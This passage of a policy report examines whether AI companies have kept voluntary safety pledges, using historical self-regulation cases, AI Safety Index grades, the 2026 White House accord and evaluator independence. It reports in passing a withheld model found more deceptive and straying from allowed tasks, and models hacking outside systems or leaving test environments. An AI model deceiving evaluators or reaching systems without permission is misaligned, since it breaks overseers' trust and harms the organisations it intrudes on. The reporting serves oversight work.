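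These are good reasons to interpret the research carefully, but they don't explain why Meta kept it from the public. Zuckerberg and Mosseri had described the reassuring evidence, and outsiders couldn't have known that the company also held worrying evidence. If Meta had published the studies with the caveats it later added, psychologists could have argued about the studies two years sooner. Scientists asked for better access in an open letter that December.

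A second set of findings came out in court filings unsealed in November 2025, in which lawyers for American school districts described an experiment that Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers alleged that Meta then ended the project and hid the result, while the company said it stopped because the method was flawed. Unlike the surveys, an experiment can show cause and effect, although participants who expect a break to help may report that it did.

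American law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so many of the people suing Meta sued over the design of its products instead. In March 2026 two juries ruled against the company. One in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The other, in Los Angeles, decided the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

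The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn that verdict, which totaled $6 million against Meta and Google (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July. YouTube, which Google owns, was also challenging the decision (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). By mid-October Meta had also reached the $18 billion settlement over children's safety that preceded the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

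The New Mexico verdict is the most relevant to safety claims because it concerned what Meta told the public. The Los Angeles jury decided whether the companies had harmed one person, which doesn't establish how often their products harm others. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so $6 million is roughly 15 minutes of revenue and $18 billion is about a month's. Even the larger sum came five years after Haugen's disclosures, when many of the teenagers in the surveys were already adults.

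### Four features compared

| Case | Measurable promise | Outside inspection | Penalty | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines | Yes, a level of precaution for each kind of experiment | Little; mostly university committees | Loss of federal grants | Strong in 1977, then weaker | Mostly kept, with some breaches |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Few; companies set their own targets | None required, but emissions data were public | Expulsion, never used | Present after Bhopal | Members cut pollution no faster than others |
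| Online privacy | Partly; clear principles but no target | FTC surveys of posted notices | Only for breaking a posted promise | Strong until 2000 | Many notices, little full protection |
| Do Not Track | No agreed meaning of "tracking" | None | None in practice | Faded after 2012 | Advertisers mostly ignored it |
| Meta and teenagers | None specific | None before the leak | None before the lawsuits | Weak before 2021 | Worrying findings stayed private |

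The nuclear and video-game schemes had all four features and did better than most of the others. The Tuck School's article similarly concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaigners and often use third parties to check compliance. King and Lenox had proposed in 2000 that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders".

Seven cases are too few to show which of the four features matters most, because the features can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The features also tend to occur together, since a government that threatens to pass a law usually starts inspecting as well. King and Lenox warn that even their study, which covers thousands of factories, is a single case.

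These cases are not a fair sample either. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and observes that such codes have emerged in industries that people already distrust or consider unsafe. Self-regulation may therefore look bad partly because troubled industries are the ones that try it. Historians also remember scandals better than trade bodies that did their job quietly for decades.

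Changes within a single case are better evidence than comparisons between cases, because more of the other conditions stay the same. The most popular websites all had privacy notices by 2000, after two years in which the FTC was openly considering a law. Advertisers promised to honour Do Not Track when they expected it to cost them little, then backed out once it looked expensive. Geneticists kept to a voluntary pause before there was money in their work, but one group broke the rules later, during the race to make insulin.

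These cases suggest that companies tend to keep promises that cost little or that others can enforce, and to neglect expensive ones when nobody outside can see the breach. They don't support the broader claim that self-regulation fails under commercial pressure. Game publishers face as much of that pressure as other companies, and most biotechnology companies followed guidelines that didn't legally bind them.

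### Maturity or disaster

Some people expect industries to accept outside scrutiny as they mature, while others think it takes a disaster. Bhopal led to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, Three Mile Island led to the nuclear industry's inspectors, and poisoned medicines led to American drug law. But people who trace laws back to disasters overlook accidents that changed nothing, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

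Asilomar is the best example of people acting before anyone was hurt. Even so, a recent accident helped build support for the pause in Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. Peterson reports that support was stronger in Britain than in the United States. The FTC's privacy surveys and Haugen's documents show that information can also create pressure without a disaster, although Congress ignored the FTC's request to protect adults' privacy.

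Time alone seems to do little to improve self-regulation. Online advertising was nearly 20 years old when its companies abandoned Do Not Track. Responsible Care did add outside checks later, but only after embarrassing findings by researchers.

Shipping came closer to maturing on its own, in response to ordinary losses more than to any one famous wreck. In 1760 London merchants and insurers founded what became Lloyd's Register, which sent surveyors to grade the condition of ships. Insurers had to pay when a rotten ship they covered sank, so they had reason to want honest inspections, and they could refuse to cover a ship without one. A teenager on Instagram also bears the risk of a bad product but has no comparable power over the company that makes it.

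## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check some of them. A few companies plainly broke a promise. More often, a company rewrote the promise before it became burdensome to keep, or disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether it had kept it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

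In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

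*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a rubric based on the commitments, giving credit for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a summary of the results, puts the average at 53%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

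Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The companies also did badly on helping outsiders report flaws, averaging 34%.

The rubric could give credit only for what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public. A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its model weights. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies had done so.

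The vague wording made scoring even harder. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it is hard to say what a business-software company like Salesforce had promised to test.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and set out the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

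Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a certain date. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, did so in February 2025 and concluded that companies had fallen short. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both promised to publish a framework by that month. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published one by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, so both clearly broke their promise.

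Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by then. The institute's reviewers complained that the frameworks rarely gave numerical thresholds, which leaves a company free to decide after a test what counts as dangerous.

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the American public radio station WBUR reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The broadcast, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), covered the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index.

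The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies, up to 3 June. They used company policies, research papers, benchmark scores, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. The experts judged each company against a fixed standard rather than against the others, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought mattered most. The institute averaged their grades.

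| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

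Small changes in these grades mean little, because between the two editions the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work, and one new expert joined the panel. The report also gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Weaker pledges to pause

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

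Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its precautions could not keep up with its models' abilities. It allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a dangerous AI. Version 3.0, from early 2026, replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing.

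OpenAI made a narrower change in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The institute's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

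Anthropic defended its change openly. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had been under real pressure but did not believe this had led it to make unreasonable decisions.

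Kaplan is right that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its pledge was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when stopping was costly. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose safety commitments reduced their returns. Their prediction came before the changes, so it is better evidence for their explanation than the same argument made today would be.

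Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise rather than breaking it the way Mistral and Z.ai did. That is more honest, but it gives the public little more protection, because a pledge that a company can cancel at any time is mostly a statement of its current intentions.

Some parts of the frameworks became stronger. Anthropic's provides for outsiders to review its risk reports. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the risks of models that only its own staff use, and Meta's describes possible threats in more detail. The institute notes that these additions came as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. So the companies wrote more about how they would study danger but committed less firmly to stopping, which is the harder promise to keep.

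Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also dropped their bans on military uses of their models. Some people would welcome that change, but the bans are another example of rules that outsiders could rely on only while the rules suited the companies.

### What a score can miss

The institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't always distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, so a secretive developer with excellent security could score worse than a more open one with mediocre security.

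The survey provides information only about companies that answer it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was xAI's first refusal since the index began. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which outsiders could not have learned from the launch date.

The grades also depend on the choice of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers who worried less about extinction might have given higher grades for "existential safety", where no company got better than a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

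Mistral told Axios that the method penalises models that anyone can download, because the businesses that use them add their own safety controls. It argued that there is also a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe. The complaint about downloadable models is reasonable for some indicators, such as protection against people retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since a company can publish one for a downloadable model.

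The finding about pause pledges is stronger than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework and check that the wording changed, even a critic who thinks the institute is far too gloomy.

### Releases that companies held back

Companies held back some powerful models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but restricted access to it because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. A developer that cared only about sales would have been tempted to sell that ability to anyone.

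Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos were purely voluntary only for a short time. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in early May that the White House opposed the company's plan to give more people access. Anthropic's own caution therefore can't fully explain why access stayed limited after that.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a direct test of self-regulation. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

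OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a finished product, so its safety tests had some influence. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a later model was good enough. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported the day after the Reuters story that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Both reports could be accurate, and the hacking may have made the company more cautious.

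These cases don't show how often a company puts safety first. A company has good reason to publicise a model it held back, while the public usually hears about an ignored warning only if somebody leaks it. Outsiders could calculate a rate only if they knew how many models failed the company's own tests and how many of those it released anyway.

Companies have also published evidence that no law required. Anthropic released its first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work in October 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, and let METR review it. In 2026 it reported four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission, while Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026) describes all three companies' disclosures in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'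 Safety Accord*. Such disclosures are better evidence of good faith than a pledge, because they can lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

Safety disclosure is much less common for AI agents, products that can carry out tasks such as booking travel for a user. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading agents had their own formal safety documents. A developer may document a model at length but publish nothing about an agent that uses it to spend customers' money.

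### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments.

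Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
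4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, though *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

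The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the questions the statement left open.

| Layer | Deadline | Still undefined |
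|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, and when they must be fully in place |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish, and how much it must see |
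| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What follows if it finds a breach |

The board committees could therefore meet before any auditor has reported. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most basic audit to take weeks or months, and these auditors may start work only at the end of December. A committee that met on 31 January might have little to review except what the company says about itself.

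The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines and nobody to follow them up. By January it should be possible to tell whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs mandatory repairs, clear responsibilities and a way to tell other affected parties when a product fails. The accord covers part of this by making the board responsible for repairs, but a board that wants to launch a product on time is poorly placed to enforce repairs that would delay it.

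### Promises that depend on rivals

Suppose two developers would both prefer that they both pause, but either would lose its investors if it paused alone. Each promises to pause if the other does. They keep their promises if both pause, but also if neither does, because the condition was never met. In the second case, each can blame the other, and a critic can't show that either has broken its word.

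More competitors make a pause less likely. Suppose that each company will pause only if it is at least 70% confident that all its rivals will too, and that it gives each rival an independent 90% chance of pausing. A company with one rival would pause. With four rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the company would carry on. With eight, the number that each company in the index has, the chance is only about 43%. With four or more rivals, then, no company would pause, even though each thinks any given rival is very likely to.

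Secrecy makes the problem worse. OpenAI's framework requires the company to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, but the rival may not have described them publicly. A nervous developer could wrongly conclude from a rival's silence that it is reckless and relax its own precautions, which would worry everyone else. A trusted outsider who could confirm that each company was keeping its promises would make conditional ones much more useful.

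The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Their proposals would require well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone can verify. The institute objects that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

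Signing the accord together may have reassured the six companies a little, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer have not signed it. A company can hire an auditor and convene a board committee without worrying much about its rivals. The hardest question is when a company must stop, and none of the four commitments specifies that.

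## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the company it checks

Each company that signed the White House accord will choose and pay its own outside auditor, and decide what the auditor may see and whether to hire it again. This control gives the auditor reasons to be lenient. An auditor that hopes to keep a client for ten years risks losing much more than one year's fee if it writes a harsh report.

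In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for the company, such as consulting. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

Companies can also end up with lenient evaluators even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that 50 strict evaluators each pass half of borderline products, 50 lenient ones each pass 90%, and companies drop any evaluator who fails their product. If each evaluator reviews one borderline product a year, about 6 strict evaluators and 36 lenient ones will still have their clients after three years.

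### Money, access, jobs and outlook

An evaluator who takes no money from a company still needs access to its models, records and staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This matters even if Anthropic makes no threats, because METR knows there will be another model to assess in a few months.

Evaluators may also hope to work for the company one day. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

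This gap has already affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the standard required, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them.

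Shared outlook is harder to measure. Gyges quotes METR as acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended.

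AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to testing them. Both points are true, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for oil inspectors, and if staff moved freely between all three. He also cites METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which one test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

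Evaluators who are friends with a company's staff could judge it too leniently, although a shared fear of AI catastrophe could also make them too harsh. A shared outlook probably affects which questions evaluators ask more than how strictly they judge the answers. If evaluators and developers both worry mainly about biological weapons and runaway AI, neither may spend much time checking whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier.

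### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have used a large field experiment to test how much an auditor's incentives matter. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

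A random 240 plants stayed in the old system, in which each plant chose its auditor and negotiated a price. The other 233 spent two years under a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was usually too little to cover proper measurements.
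- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's plant readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors there that this might happen. Comparing the two sets of readings showed how often those auditors had reported illegal pollution as legal.

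| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles that the engineers put there | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The low price of audits suggests that some auditors skipped measurements and made up numbers that wouldn't attract attention.

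The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Better auditors choosing to join the new system could explain at most part of the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported higher pollution when the plant didn't choose or pay them.

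### Which part worked, and what it means for AI

The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system received all the parts. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and spot checks are a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still wins business.

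Under the old system, Gujarat certified its auditors, threatened to disqualify those who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The auditors still misreported 29% of the readings. This is discouraging for anyone who expects accreditation and rotation to make AI auditors independent.

The same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, and there is little reason to think AI evaluators are immune. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because an engineer can check a pollution auditor's figure by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney, while two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. An AI evaluator also needs much more cooperation from the company than a pollution auditor does.

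The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the audited plants. Most AI developers face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation, so more truthful reports might not lead to safer models.

### Privacy seals

Certification can also attract untrustworthy customers. In the 2000s, websites could pay the company TRUSTe to certify their privacy policies and display its seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared roughly 500,000 popular websites, certified and uncertified, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and dangerous downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

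Edelman's explanation was that the seal attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. This is adverse selection, which happens when the people keenest to accept an offer are those the other side least wants to attract. A well-known shop gained little from a seal because customers already trusted it, but a dubious site could gain a lot, and TRUSTe's checks were too lax to keep it out. BBBOnLine, a rival programme with stricter requirements, did not have the same problem.

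SiteAdvisor's tests covered more than privacy, and Edelman had his own conflict of interest because he advised the service. But the Federal Trade Commission later found independent evidence that TRUSTe's checks were lax. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised.

Frontier AI doesn't yet show this adverse selection. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators more access than most of their competitors have, and also received the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index. Adverse selection becomes more likely once customers or insurers start asking for a certificate, because companies with poor safeguards will then look for the easiest one to get.

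### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an aircraft manufacturer's employees do much of the work of approving its new airliners. Boeing pays and manages the engineers who do this at its factories. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without clearly telling the FAA officials who decided how to train pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

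The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a professional duty to the regulator, but Boeing managed them and decided their promotions. A congressional investigation later obtained a 2016 survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so public employees had also become too close to the company. American aviation had used delegation for decades, during which flying became extremely safe. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for Boeing to interfere with their work.

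Unlike Boeing's certifiers, embedded AI evaluators are employed by someone other than the company they check. The internal safety teams in the White House accord are more like Boeing's certifiers, except that no regulator has to approve their members.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Academics and hobbyists often test AI models without any payment from the developer, but usually with only an ordinary customer's access.

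METR sees much more and takes no money from the companies for its evaluations. It relies on donations and, according to its donation page, *METR*, can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies do give it free access to their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head said that several of them provide this access for general research as well as for evaluations. A company could therefore disrupt METR's other work too by withdrawing access. This kind of support can be worth a lot, as with OpenAI's $400,000 worth of processing for the Hugging Face investigation.

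Philanthropic funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in a September 2026 open letter, but Bak-Coleman traces much of the forum's money to charities whose billionaire donors have also invested in AI companies. He expects the objection that some donors have since moved those investments into charitable vehicles. That would reduce a donor's financial interest, but an evaluator could still be reluctant to upset the few charities that fund the field.

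An evaluator's investors may also include a competitor of the company it checks. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the research company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit Anthropic.

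Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is the largest commercial one. In September, each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Even if Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture in fees, Accenture could afford to lose the income, which would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its revenue.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may create a stronger conflict. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a deal to train 30,000 Accenture consultants to help customers adopt Claude. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would damage a product their colleagues are paid to promote. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so it may not be much more independent when evaluating OpenAI.

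In its October update, Anthropic defines independence in a way that rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A consulting firm of Accenture's size could meet that definition and still have good reason to protect Claude's reputation. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

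Taxpayers fund the British and American testing institutes, but governments have interests of their own. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, while its AI Security Institute was testing those models. According to PBS News, officials at the American centre informally answer to a White House office. They may therefore have to worry more about displeasing the president than OpenAI.

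### Remedies

| Remedy | What it addresses | Tried elsewhere | Tried for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Payment by the company under evaluation | Gujarat had a central pool, but the researchers raised the money | For research grants, not for evaluating particular companies |
| Random or neutral assignment | The company's power to choose and drop its evaluator | Gujarat | No |
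| Mandatory disclosure | Hidden ties of any kind | Medical journals | AEF-1, which is voluntary |
| Cooling-off period | Recent or future jobs | American financial auditing | Not in AEF-1 |
| Public funding | Dependence on companies' money | Many government inspectorates | British and American institutes |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. That would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the evaluators. This should be plenty, since Brundage and colleagues put the price of their second level of audit at $1 million or more.

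The weak point of pooled funding is that companies could stop contributing if they disliked the findings. Gujarat's experiment didn't test this risk, because the plants didn't pay into the pool. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests funding audits with opt-in industry fees and having a federal clearinghouse assign the auditors. A company that expected a bad report could presumably opt out, so a compulsory fee would be safer.

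Legislators have been reluctant to take the choice of auditor away from companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex investments, because banks had been shopping around for good ratings. The final law only told regulators to study the idea, and they never adopted it. But Gujarat's pollution board began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, after seeing the results of an experiment that tested the approach.

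Random assignment would be harder in AI. Only two or three groups may be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, and the best of them may already have ties to the developer. A neutral body could still choose among them, but it would sometimes have to choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and an independent evaluator with little experience. The regulator that Brundage and colleagues propose could help by inspecting auditors' work, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

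Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the greater exaggeration. An AI evaluation differs greatly from a laboratory game with coins, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

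Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers recently worked on its audit for the firm. A similar rule for AI would discourage evaluators from using an evaluation to win a job at the company, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field that is already short of people. A ban on discussing jobs with the company during an evaluation would have much smaller drawbacks, and evaluators could adopt it immediately.

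None of these remedies gives an evaluator a right of access. A company that pays into a pool and accepts whichever evaluator it is assigned can still end access after the first bad report. The law could prevent this by letting a regulator decide who gets access, as the EU does for researchers who want data from large platforms. Until then, a company could show good faith by signing a multi-year access agreement that it cannot cancel.

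## Whether outsiders can test a claim whose evidence is secret

Even an evaluator with guaranteed access and no ties to the company has to convince people who can't see the evidence. METR has tried to do this several times with Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews of the February and August 2026 reports are the most useful examples because METR found fault with both reports and told readers how much they would have to take on trust.

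### Four kinds of access

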